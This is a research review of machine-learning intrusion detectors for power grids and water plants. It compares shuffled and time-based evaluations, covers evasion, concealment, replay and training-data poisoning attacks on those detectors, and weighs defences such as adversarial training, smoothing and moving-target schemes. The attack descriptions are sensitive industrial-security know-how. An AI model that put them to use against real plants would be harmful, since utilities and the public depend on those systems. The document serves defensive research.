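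## Smart-grid classifiers under stricter tests and adaptive attacks

Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on recorded data from a smart grid. Its macro-F1 was 0.96 when they shuffled the data before testing and 0.88 when they tested the model only on later data. When a simulated attacker adjusted the data in response to the detector, the score fell from 0.96 to as low as 0.34.

### Five classifiers and 1,529 windows

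The recordings pair network traffic with electrical measurements. Hoque and colleagues divided them into 1,529 half-second windows, 352 from normal operation and 204 to 254 from each of five attacks. The attacks were a backdoor, password guessing, false readings, ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an intruder remote control of a device. Each window has 22 physical features, such as the average and spread of a voltage, and 12 network features, such as the number of packets. The classifiers had to assign each window to one of the six classes, so macro-F1 here is the average of six F1 scores.

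Neighbouring windows are nearly alike because little changes on a grid or its network in half a second. In a shuffled five-fold test, researchers split the windows at random into five parts and test the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Each neighbour of a test window has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so about 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour there. A classifier can do well by recognising these near-copies, even if it has learned little about attacks.

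To avoid this, the team trained each classifier on the first half of every class's recording and tested it on the next 15%. They then moved the dividing point forward in steps until they had tested on the final 15%. The test data always came after the training data. The table compares the average of these eight tests with the shuffled test.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, shuffled | Macro-F1, later data | Drop |
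|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Time-delay network | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the five classifiers, combines the features in a single weighted sum. The other four scored within 0.03 of each other on later data. The forest's score ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 over the eight tests, so the choice of test affected their scores more than the choice of classifier, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between classifiers means little.

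The time-delay network, a feed-forward network that takes the current window and the four before it as input, had the highest shuffled score and the largest drop. Consecutive inputs share four of their five windows, so shuffling can put most of a test input into the training set. This probably explains the score of 0.99.

Near-copies account for only part of the forest's drop. In an intermediate test, Hoque and colleagues kept neighbouring windows together but let the forest train on data from both before and after the test period, and macro-F1 was 0.93. They attribute the rest of the drop to drift, or changes in conditions during the recordings. A smaller training set could also have lowered the scores, since the first of the eight tests used only half the data. But the scores tended to fall as the training set grew, which points to drift.

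Splitting the data by time can still leave leaks. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* warns that windows can overlap the split and that researchers may rescale the features using the whole recording.

### One recording session for each attack

Even the scores on later data are upper bounds, because each class came from its own recording session. As with the body temperatures in the medical data, a classifier can learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. The forest's two most important features were the number of packets and their total length, and either could reflect how busy the network was that day. Testing on a later part of the same session would not reveal this.

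The sessions were also short. The 352 normal windows total about three minutes, so "later data" here means data from a minute or two later, while a utility would want to use a detector for months.

The false readings in this dataset were also easy to detect. The forest had an F1 of 1.00 for them on about 63 test windows. Hoque and colleagues found that the attack had raised the variability of the current to about eleven standard deviations above normal. They attribute the perfect score to this and do not expect the same score on stealthy attacks.

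A better dataset would include several classes in one session. Researchers could then use a check described in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), which keeps the detector's scores fixed and moves the labelled attack periods to random places in the recording. If the detector seems to do just as well with the wrong attack times, it has probably responded to the recording as a whole. The check cannot work on a session with only one class, because there are no attack periods to move.

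### Near-copies in a standard grid dataset

Shuffling caused a much larger error on a Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory dataset that many studies of grid detectors use. The data come from a test rig with two generators and four protective relays, and are split into 15 files with 128 features per row. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, trained LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, to separate attacks from natural events.

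| | Shuffled rows | Whole files kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows with a near-copy in the training set | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| Macro-F1 of LightGBM | 0.905 | 0.594 |

Attacks make up 71% of the rows. Guessing at random in that proportion would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50, and labelling every row an attack would give 0.415. LightGBM scored 0.594, only slightly better than guessing, and labelled most natural events as attacks. Retuning it for the stricter test raised the score by only about 0.01.

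Five earlier studies that Islam and Shihavuddin reviewed reported accuracy or macro-F1 between 0.89 and 0.94 on this dataset. All five took both training and test rows from every file.

The shuffled test also gave a misleading ranking. Three newer neural models scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on shuffled rows, far behind LightGBM. When the test used whole files, all four models scored 0.59 or 0.60. LightGBM had apparently led because it was better at exploiting near-copies.

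*Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) points out that testing a detector on unseen files from the same dataset does not test it on new kinds of attack, because nearly all the files contain the same 37 scenarios. In a harder, five-class version of the task, no model tested in the paper exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.45 on whole files. The task is difficult partly because the false readings are designed to imitate genuine faults, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the classifier is poor.

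Shuffling inflates scores more on some datasets than on others. Islam and Shihavuddin also simulated the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, with one snapshot every 15 minutes. None of the test snapshots had a near-copy in the training set, and testing on whole days lowered macro-F1 by only 0.009 and 0.026. On satellite data, *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of about 92% for two networks on shuffled rows, and 82% and 85% when the attack occurrences in the test set were separate from those in training.

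The inflation does not always show up in macro-F1. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), which uses traffic from internet-connected devices, LightGBM had a recall of 81% on separate recordings and 93% on shuffled data. Macro-F1 was about 88% in both tests, because the detector trained on shuffled data also raised more false alarms.

In Zaro's experiments on office-style network traffic, testing on later data instead of a random split lowered the random forest's recall on known attacks only slightly, from 100% to 99.5%. But its false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to 1.6%, and its recall on attack types left out of training fell from 76% to 70%.

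### Four attackers with different knowledge

All the tests so far used attacks recorded in advance. Hoque and colleagues then simulated four attackers who altered the forest's input features, each by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The attackers differed in what they could learn about the detector and which features they could change.

They also tested a defence called adversarial training, in which the detector's builders add altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. In its ideal form, it chooses the classifier h that minimises

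average of max loss(h(x + δ), y)

where x is a training window, y its correct label and δ any permitted change. The maximum means that the classifier trains against the worst change for each window. In practice, researchers use the worst changes that they can find.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Features changed | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none; the changes are random | Physical | 0.79 | 0.93 |
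| Transferred | A stand-in model, not the detector itself | Physical | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive | The detector's own responses | Physical | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive, joint | The detector's own responses | Physical and network | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Adversarial training helped against all four attackers, but the strongest still lowered the forest's score far more than switching from shuffled to later test data had. The starting score of 0.96 matches the shuffled test, so a forest tested on later data would start lower.

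The forest's macro-F1 of 0.34 doesn't show how many attacks would have gone unnoticed, because macro-F1 also counts confusing one attack with another as an error. The simulated attackers aimed for any wrong label, and a forest that mistakes ransomware for a reverse shell still raises an alarm. With these six classes, labelling every window normal would give a macro-F1 of only 0.06, so the altered windows still contained information that the forest could use.

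### Why these attacks are bounds

The attackers in the table directly edited numbers that the detector calculates from the data, which a real intruder could not do. For example, the average current, average voltage and power in each window depend on one another, but the simulated attacker could change each one separately. The network features are even harder to control, because changing the packet count would require adding or blocking messages, which would affect several other features. The dataset also lacks a map of the grid, so Hoque and colleagues could not check whether any grid could have produced the altered values.

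They therefore treat the results as bounds on the damage. Any realistic attack within the same limits is one the simulated attacker could have made, so it should do no more harm than the worst attack possible within those limits. But the macro-F1 of 0.34 is only the worst result their search found, and a better search might have lowered it further.

On a grid with a working state estimator, many feature-level attacks would also fail because the residual test would catch them. Islam and Shihavuddin altered readings on their simulated grids without keeping them consistent with the physics, and the test flagged every altered row. It also flagged every row with random noise of the same size.

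Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, describe the same obstacle for attack methods borrowed from image recognition, where a small change to a picture can mislead a classifier while the picture looks the same to a person. On a grid, changes that reliably misled the classifier also made the readings inconsistent enough for the residual test to detect.

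### When a weak attack makes a detector look robust

The adaptive attack lowered the undefended forest's score to 0.67. Under the same limits on the same features, the transferred attack did no more damage than random changes (0.80 and 0.79). Someone who tested only those two might wrongly conclude that knowing the detector helps an attacker little.

Hoque and colleagues attribute the similar results to "gradient masking". Many standard attacks rely on the gradient, which is how much a small change in each input would affect the score. A forest's score stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps when one of them crosses a cut-off, so it has no useful gradient. These attacks therefore have to use a different model as a stand-in. They may do badly because the stand-in differs from the forest, so their failure is not evidence that the forest is hard to mislead.

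Islam and Shihavuddin found a more extreme case on the relay dataset. They tested detectors that used eight summary features and were trained on shuffled rows. One was a support vector machine with a quantum kernel, which uses a simulated quantum circuit to measure how similar two samples are.

| Detector | Macro-F1, unaltered data | Macro-F1, transferred attack | Lowest macro-F1 in any attack tested |
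|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-kernel support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| LightGBM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The quantum-kernel detector looked the most robust under the transferred attack, keeping 89% of its score, but its original score was not far above the roughly 0.50 expected from random guessing. Under stronger attacks it did worst of all, getting almost every label wrong. The results for the three tree-based detectors may still be too favourable, because Islam and Shihavuddin did not test them against an attacker with full knowledge of the trees.

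The same study shows that a large fall in macro-F1 can mean either a flood of false alarms or missed attacks. Islam and Shihavuddin trained detectors on all 128 features, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then altered both attack rows and normal rows. LightGBM, XGBoost and logistic regression flagged 92% to 94% of the normal rows, while the random forest caught only 1% of the attacks. An operator would notice the flood of alarms at once, even without knowing the cause, but would get no warning from the random forest that anything had changed. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the random forest also produced a flood of alarms.

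Some attacks appear to succeed only because the detector is sensitive to noise. On the simulated grids, random noise of half a standard deviation made every accurate detector flag at least 99% of normal rows, so an attack of that size would have looked highly effective even if its design had contributed nothing. Islam and Shihavuddin therefore compared attacks with random noise at a tenth of a standard deviation. For all detectors that had started with a macro-F1 of 0.98 or more, the attack lowered the score to between 0.28 and 0.33, while noise left it between 0.35 and 0.91.

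A classifier's success against altered versions of known attacks is also weak evidence that it will detect new types of attack. Zaro's random forest still detected 99.8% of known attacks after small adversarial changes, but it detected a far smaller share of the attack types left out of its training.

### Attacks confined to physically possible states

Hoque and colleagues removed the main objection to feature-level attacks by simulating attacks on the 14-bus grid. The attacker could choose only false readings that fit a possible grid state under the simplified linear model, and the residual test cannot detect such readings. The detector, the random forest trained on raw readings, had a macro-F1 of 0.97 before any adaptation.

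Raw readings, unlike residuals, include the reported state, so the forest could learn which states are unusual. Suppose the voltage angles at two neighbouring buses normally differ by 1° to 3°, and false readings imply a difference of 7°. A decision tree that has learned a cut-off at 4° will raise an alarm.

Islam and Shihavuddin also found that such attacks are easy to detect before the attacker adapts. Their best classical detector used only eight summary features and had a macro-F1 above 0.99 on both simulated grids, even though the attacked readings passed the residual test as often as normal ones.

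The same example suggests that adaptation works because the tree learned which differences were unusual in its training data, not how to tell whether a reported difference is true. A reported difference of 2.5° could be true or false, and the 4° cut-off would not detect a false one.

The forest's macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33 when the attacker adapted to it. On a balanced two-class test, a program that labels everything normal gets the same macro-F1, with an accuracy of 0.50. Its precision for the normal class is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, and its F1 for attacks is zero.

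The comparison is fair here because Hoque and colleagues used 1,200 normal and 1,200 attack states and kept 30% for testing. A program that labelled everything an attack would also have a macro-F1 of 0.33, but the attacker's aim was to make attacks look normal. If the forest still labelled about 97% of normal states correctly, a score of 0.33 means it caught at most about 1% of the attacks. The forest on recorded data scored similarly under the joint attack (0.34), but this was far above what a constant label would achieve with six classes.

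The 0.33 may still overstate the danger to the grid. Hoque and colleagues describe an upper limit on the false shift in this test but no lower limit, so some of the undetected attacks might have changed the estimated state very little.

A second test addressed this by requiring the attacker to keep a meaningful error in one chosen part of the state. It also assumed that some power lines have no meters, which gives the detector less information and leaves the attacker fewer readings to keep consistent.

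| Detector with limited metering | Macro-F1 without adaptation | Recall on adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial training | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Hoque and colleagues retrained the detector with added attacks that were physically possible, including some that had evaded the forest. Recall doubled, but the detector still missed 47% of attacks. They report that adversarial training helped much less when the added attacks didn't have to be physically possible.

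An attacker who must keep the readings physically consistent depends more on knowing the detector. On the 118-bus grid, Islam and Shihavuddin found that physically consistent attacks designed for a neural network did only about a third as much damage to tree-based detectors as attacks without that constraint, and on the 14-bus grid about a fifth as much. When the attacker had full knowledge of a feed-forward network, however, consistent attacks lowered that network's macro-F1 from at least 0.988 to 0.30 on both grids.

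That last figure probably exaggerates the number of missed attacks, because Islam and Shihavuddin also altered normal rows. A normal row shifted to another possible state is itself a false reading, so an operator might consider an alarm on it justified, but the scoring counts that alarm as an error.

### What the defences cost

In the limited-metering test, adversarial training doubled recall and lowered macro-F1 on unadapted attacks by only 0.05. In other experiments, it did much more harm. Islam and Shihavuddin trained a feed-forward network entirely on altered examples, and in all ten runs it labelled nearly everything an attack, even on unaltered data. Such a detector is hard to mislead only because it barely responds to its input. When they trained a quantum model the same way, its score under attack rose by 0.34, which would look like a success on its own, but in eight of ten runs the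 model also labelled nearly everything an attack.

Randomized smoothing is a different approach. The detector classifies many copies of a window with random noise added and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + u)

Here f is the original classifier and u is the noise. A small change to the input affects a majority vote over noisy copies less than it affects a single decision. For each input, the method can also provide a distance within which no change alters the label. Hoque and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.80 under the adaptive attack, which is better than the 0.67 without a defense and about the same as the 0.82 with adversarial training. They did not calculate a guaranteed macro-F1 from the distances.

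The smoothed forest had a false-positive rate of 9.1%. At two windows a second, it would flag about eleven normal windows a minute, which is too many for a control room to handle, though neighbouring ones might merge into a single alarm. Hoque and colleagues say that smoothing raised the rate to this level, but it may already have been high. In one random split, the undefended forest also mislabelled about 9% of normal windows as attacks.

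The forest was also tested with low-confidence windows left unclassified. On unaltered data, the least certain 20% of windows contained 88% of the errors, and macro-F1 on the rest was 0.993. A person or a slower program would then have to examine the uncertain windows, about 24 a minute at this rate.

Knapińska and Furdek (2025), in *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors*, found a trade-off between speed and resilience in attack detectors for fibre-optic networks. They compared a support vector machine, XGBoost and a feed-forward neural network before and after making them faster, and tested each model's resilience to malicious noise in its inputs.

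*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) reports the strongest results for a grid defence. It first tests four neural-network defences that are "static", meaning the detector stays fixed after training. Two of them are forms of adversarial training. Accuracy was between 89.5% and 98.9% on normal readings and unadapted attacks. When the attacker knew the current detector in full and adapted to it, all four defences detected none of the attacks on any of the three grids tested.

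This seems to contradict the recall of 0.53 that Hoque and colleagues achieved with adversarial training, but their attacker knew less. It could observe the forest's responses, while the attacker in the other study had complete knowledge of the neural network. Recall might therefore fall below 0.53 against a better-informed attacker.

Chen and colleagues proposed changing the detector and the grid regularly, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In this "moving target" defence, ten neural networks vote on each set of readings, and the operator trains ten new ones at intervals. Devices also slightly change the reactance of some power lines, which affects how power divides among the lines. False readings that matched the old grid may then not match the new one.

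| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Adapted attacks detected | Training time | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten networks | 94.2% | 64 minutes | none |
| Residual test with large line changes | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Pool of ten networks with small line changes | over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

Each change to the lines raises the cost of generation because it moves the grid away from its cheapest way of operating. This cost excludes the price of the devices, which Chen and colleagues assume the grid already has. Combining the two parts allowed much smaller changes to the lines and reduced training time, since the pool needed only one network with adversarial training instead of six. Once trained, a pool took less than 0.2 milliseconds to classify a set of readings.

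The comparison with the static defences favours the moving target because the attacker knew the current settings of the static detectors but only the old settings of the moving ones. The detection rate of over 99% therefore depends on the operator changing the system before an attacker can learn the new settings. Chen and colleagues estimate, citing earlier research, that changes every few hours would be enough. They did not test an attacker with inside access to each new pool.

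False alarms could also be a problem. Chen and colleagues report over 99% accuracy on normal readings and unadapted attacks together. If the two were equally common in the test, the false-positive rate could have been almost 2%. At one estimate a minute, that would mean up to 29 false alarms a day.

Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend moving-target defences for grids because an attacker may have a long time to study a fixed detector. Chen and Lakshminarayana co-wrote that report, so it is not independent support for the method. Chen and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation, and they describe testing it on large real grids, with communication delays and faulty data, as a next step.

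## Water-plant detectors under attack: altered readings and altered training data

Tests of water-plant detectors trained only on normal data have reached opposite conclusions about altered readings. A 2019 study found that attackers could escape detection only by giving up the damage the attack was meant to cause. A 2020 study used false signals that no working plant could have produced, and cut the recall of three out of four published detectors to 7% or less. The results differ mainly because the second attacker could send the detector different readings from those the controller received. Attackers can also alter the training data. In a 2026 test, adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 scores of four detectors by roughly half or more.

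### When the controller and the detector get the same readings

In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) tested small convolutional networks and autoencoders on data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The autoencoder had an F1 of 0.844 on the recorded attacks, which is typical for detectors tested on SWaT. The simulated attacker had time to prepare, could alter several sensors and knew everything about the detector, including its weights. But any false reading went to both the controller and the detector.

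This gives the attacker two conflicting requirements. In the water-tank example, an attacker who wants the tank to overflow has to keep the reported level below 4 m, or the controller will stop the pump. But a detector that also reads the pump's state predicts that the level will keep rising while the pump runs. A reported level that rises as predicted avoids detection, but it also causes the controller to stop the pump before the tank overflows.

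Kravchik and Shabtai took 18 SWaT attacks that relied on false sensor readings and searched for versions that the detector would miss. One attack used a false high level to make a tank run dry. When the detector modelled only that level sensor, the search found an undetected version that kept the false high level. When the detector modelled one more sensor, the undetected version no longer contained the false high level, so the tank would not have run dry. Autoencoders gave the same result. For some other attacks, the search failed even against a model of a single sensor, and it always failed when the attacker could make only small changes.

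In a water plant, the laws of physics, signal continuity and the controller's logic may limit which readings can occur together. An image classifier's inputs have no such limits, which may be why image classifiers are easier to mislead than water-plant detectors.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, though. Kravchik and Shabtai don't report recall before and after the search, so it is hard to tell how much protection the second sensor provided across the 18 attacks. They also worked with recordings, so they inferred the loss of physical effect from the altered readings instead of observing it in a tank. They acknowledge that attacks outside the dataset might succeed. A failed search also doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. For example, stronger attacks defeated the quantum-kernel detector on grid data.

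### When the attacker only has to mislead the detector

The 2019 study was partly a response to *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, the attacker had already disturbed the process in some other way and altered only the readings on their way to the detector. The false readings had to look normal but didn't have to make a pump or valve do anything.

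One study tested an autoencoder on two water-distribution datasets, BATADAL from a simulated town network and WADI from a real testbed. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector lowered its recall from 0.60 to 0.14 on BATADAL and from 0.68 to 0.12 on WADI. On WADI, the attacker needed to control only four of the 82 readings. In a trial on the live testbed, the detector caught four of five manipulations when they were unconcealed and none when they were concealed.

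The relationships between sensor readings gave the BATADAL detector some protection against replay attacks. Replaying old readings defeated the detector completely if the attacker controlled every reading. If the attacker controlled fewer than about 95% of them, recall rose above its original value, because the old readings no longer matched the genuine ones.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, then asked whether the false readings had to be plausible. Their attacker had recorded normal operation but knew neither the plant's physics nor the detector's thresholds. As before, the attacker altered only what the detector received. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors from papers at leading security conferences. In the table, "implausible signals" are false readings that break the physical rules of the process, and the column gives the lowest recall for any of them.

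| Detector | What it checks | Original recall | Recall, implausible signals | Recall, all readings replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | One sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules | Relations among sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Forecasting | One sensor against its own past | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | Three sensors at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

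Erba and Tippenhauer say that a human operator would easily spot these signals. Three of the detectors had evidently learned something about the readings' usual values, but not how a water plant behaves.

Some of the figures need careful interpretation. The forecasting detector missed 72% of attack samples even before any manipulation, so its recall had less room to fall than that of the others. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the forecasting and rule-based detectors from published descriptions, and they could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI. They used BATADAL for both. One type of implausible signal slightly raised the recall of both rebuilt detectors rather than lowering it.

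Under a full replay, the support vector machine detected no attack samples and flagged 4% of normal samples as attacks. Because the test set was roughly balanced, this gave an accuracy of 48%.

In a follow-up, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2022) examined six detectors and found them generally vulnerable to attackers who knew neither the process nor the detector.

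### Why the support vector machine survived

The surviving detector compared the readings of three sensors with one another and with the same sensors' readings 100 time steps later. To evade detection, a false signal therefore had to match both how the sensors relate to each other and how they change over time. To find out which of these requirements mattered, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of the input and retrained the detector.

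| Input | Original recall | Recall, implausible signals | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Three sensors, one moment | 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00, depending on the signal | 2% |
| One sensor, two moments | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3% |
| One sensor, one moment | 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 1% |
| Three sensors, two moments, normal-only training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14% |

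All five versions performed almost perfectly on the original attacks, so an ordinary evaluation would have given no reason to prefer the first. The first version was resistant because it combined readings from several sensors at two points in time.

The last row shows a test of whether the original support vector machine resisted the signals because it trained on both normal and attack data, unlike most detectors for water plants. A one-class version trained only on normal data also resisted them, but it flagged one normal sample in seven, too many for a control room to accept. Erba and Tippenhauer did not raise its threshold to see whether the resistance would last at a tolerable false-positive rate.

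A detector can read many sensors and still miss attacks. The rule-based detector also related sensors and actuators to each other, yet its recall fell to about 0.01 when the attacker controlled only 4 of 43 readings. Its rules apply only in the situations they describe, so readings outside those situations may not break any rule, whereas the support vector machine scores every sample.

Its success is still limited. It monitored only three simulated sensors, and recall fell to 0.77 when the attacker replayed two of them. Erba and Tippenhauer also did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the support vector machine. They later report in *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attacker with full knowledge completely evaded a wide range of detectors, including some that do not use neural networks.

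### Is physical plausibility a protection?

Erba and Tippenhauer object that Kravchik and Shabtai had "weakened" the attacker from the earlier study to demonstrate robustness. The objection is fair regarding access, but Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker knew every weight in the detector, while the one in *No Need to Know Physics* knew almost nothing about it. The more knowledgeable attacker still achieved less, so access probably explains more of the disagreement than knowledge does.

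Kravchik and Shabtai defend the narrower access as more realistic. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) do the same in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They argue that many plants have sensors scattered over a large area, while the controller sits in a guarded building, so an attacker could replace or reprogram a remote sensor without getting into the protected network behind the controller.

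This reasonably describes an attack on a remote tank, but not the intrusions in the 2026 joint advisory, in which attackers altered control logic and the values on operators' displays. An intruder with that access may well be able to show the controller one value and the detector another. A utility that relies on Kravchik and Shabtai's result should first make sure that its detector gets its data by a route the attacker can't reach.

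Detector design explains much of the remaining difference, and on this point the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, the most resistant detectors compared linked sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker evaded a model of one sensor even with the narrower access, and two of the three detectors that failed in Erba and Tippenhauer's test also checked each sensor separately.

Checking whether readings are physically consistent with one another protects a plant only if the attacker cannot alter all of them. An attacker who controls every reading can replay data from normal operation, which would pass the check. The same condition applied to the power grid, where one trustworthy angle measurement could expose an otherwise undetectable attack.

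To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run the same attacks against the same detectors on the same process, with every detector set to the same false-positive rate. They could then vary the attacker's access separately from the attacker's knowledge. They would also have to measure the physical damage, since an attack that goes undetected because it has become harmless is a success for the defender. Neither side ran such a test. In Erba and Tippenhauer's main comparison, the false-positive rates ranged from 1% to 9%, and the detectors used different data.

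In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues point out that tests on recordings assume an attacker who can see and alter data anywhere in the plant without delay. To create more realistic conditions, they built an emulated water network with simulated pipes and tanks but working industrial communications, and made 25 attempts to conceal attacks from an autoencoder.

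The attacks were much less effective in the emulated network than on recordings. One method that needed no knowledge of the detector had lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.14 on the BATADAL recordings. In the emulated network, it lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.81 for one attack and from 1.00 to 0.80 for another. Some other attempts raised recall, in one case from 0.35 to 0.47. The largest relative drop, from 0.25 to 0.05, was partly accidental, because network errors had left some reported values out of date.

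These figures suggest that tests on recordings overstate what an attacker can achieve. But they don't show that the detector is reliable, since it missed one tank attack completely even when nobody tried to conceal it.

### Teaching a detector the wrong normal

The attacks described so far altered the input to a fixed detector. Raman and colleagues recommended regular retraining for plants that change over time, but this also gives an attacker an opportunity to alter the training data, because a normal-only detector treats whatever is in that data as normal.

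*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) concluded that autoencoders for physical processes resist such "poisoning" better than detectors in fields such as malware detection. Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues showed that an attacker could still succeed. Their attacker controlled one sensor, knew the detector and its retraining schedule, and wanted one particular later attack to pass as normal. The detector retrained only on data that had not raised an alarm, so the altered data also had to avoid raising one.

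In simulations based on seven SWaT attacks, the attacker usually succeeded, but often only after supplying a large amount of altered data. On artificial test signals, the altered data was sometimes several times the size of the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues see this as some inherent robustness, since a slow attack gives operators time to notice it and ordinary changes in the plant may undo its effect. The two 2020 papers are therefore compatible, since poisoning is possible but can be slow. Neither the attacks nor the defences have been tested on a running plant.

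### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Training data can also be contaminated without a skilled attacker, for example when someone forgets to label an incident, records the wrong start time or merges the wrong files. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues in August 2026, measured how much such contamination harms eleven normal-only detectors on SWaT data.

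The researchers contaminated the normal training data in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal state, or adding noise to existing normal records. The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They did not optimise the contamination against any detector, so an attacker who did might do more harm with the same number of records. The validation and test data stayed clean.

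The table compares each detector's clean results with its worst results under contamination.

| Detector | F1, clean | Lowest F1, contaminated | Attack samples missed, clean | Highest share missed, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% | at most 72% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% | about 70–88% |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.20 | 20% | about 70–89% |
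| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% | at most 61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% | about 70–89% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% | at most 41% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% | at most 38% |
| Histogram-based detector | 0.77 | 0.76 | 34% | at most 39% |
| Cluster-based detector | 0.75 | 0.57 | 39% | at most 60% |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% | at most 43% |
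| Robust covariance | 0.73 | 0.60 | 32% | at most 58% |

Ozbek and colleagues report that the local outlier factor, the angle-based detector and nearest neighbours each missed more than about 70% of attack samples in at least one test. The upper limits in the last column follow from the lowest F1. Precision cannot exceed 1, so

recall ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

PCA had an F1 of 0.768, which means its recall was at least 0.62 and it missed at most 38% of attack samples.

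Three of the five detectors with the best clean scores fell to an F1 of about 0.2, roughly the score of a program that always raises an alarm. Much of the drop had already occurred at the lowest level of contamination. With random attack records equal to 1% of the training set, F1 fell to 0.40 for the local outlier factor, 0.34 for nearest neighbours, 0.31 for the angle-based detector and 0.44 for the long short-term memory autoencoder.

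The attack records closest to normal did less harm at low levels, but at 10% they, too, badly degraded several of the distance- and density-based detectors. Noise made little difference to any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level, and a sensor that consistently errs in one direction could have a different effect.

### Why a few neighbours can do so much damage

The three detectors whose performance fell the most score a new sample using a few similar training examples. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the fifth-closest example. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data are around the sample and around its 20 nearest neighbours, and the angle-based detector uses the directions of ten neighbours. An attack sample normally stands out because no training example is close to it. If the training data contain a few records of a similar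 attack, the attack sample has close neighbours and looks normal.

This is especially likely with SWaT. The clean training set has about 277,000 normal rows, so 1% is about 2,770 attack rows, or one for every 20 seconds of recorded attack. The three detectors were trained on samples of 50,000 rows, which would contain about 500 attack rows at the same rate. Two thirds of all attack rows come from the ten-hour pump attack, so about 330 of the 500 would too. A test row from that attack should easily have five close neighbours among them.

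Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random, so the contaminated training data included other moments of the same attacks used for testing, which made the test harsh in one respect. The results show what happens when a record of an attack slips into the training data and a very similar attack follows, but the detector might still catch a different attack.

PCA is less sensitive because it describes the training data as a whole with a few combinations of sensors. Even at the highest contamination level, attack records made up only about 9% of the training data, so those combinations still mainly reflected normal operation. The histogram-based detector also summarises all the data, and each tree in the isolation forest was built from only 256 rows, of which two or three would be attacks at the 1% level.

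The one-class support vector machine could leave up to 1% of its training rows outside its boundary. This may have helped at the lowest level of contamination, but it cannot explain why F1 fell by no more than 0.07 at any level. The detector also trained on a sample of 50,000 rows, so the amount of data does not set it apart from the three that failed. A more likely reason is that it draws one smooth boundary around the whole sample, and scattered attack records may change that boundary only a little. Ozbek and colleagues did not test this separately.

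The isolation forest detected attacks no worse after its training data was contaminated, but it had missed 42% of attack samples even before that. It could have reached that recall of about 58% by detecting little beyond the ten-hour attack, in which case it had few other detections to lose. PCA is a better compromise. Its F1 before contamination was only 0.07 below the best, and it trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for nearest neighbours.

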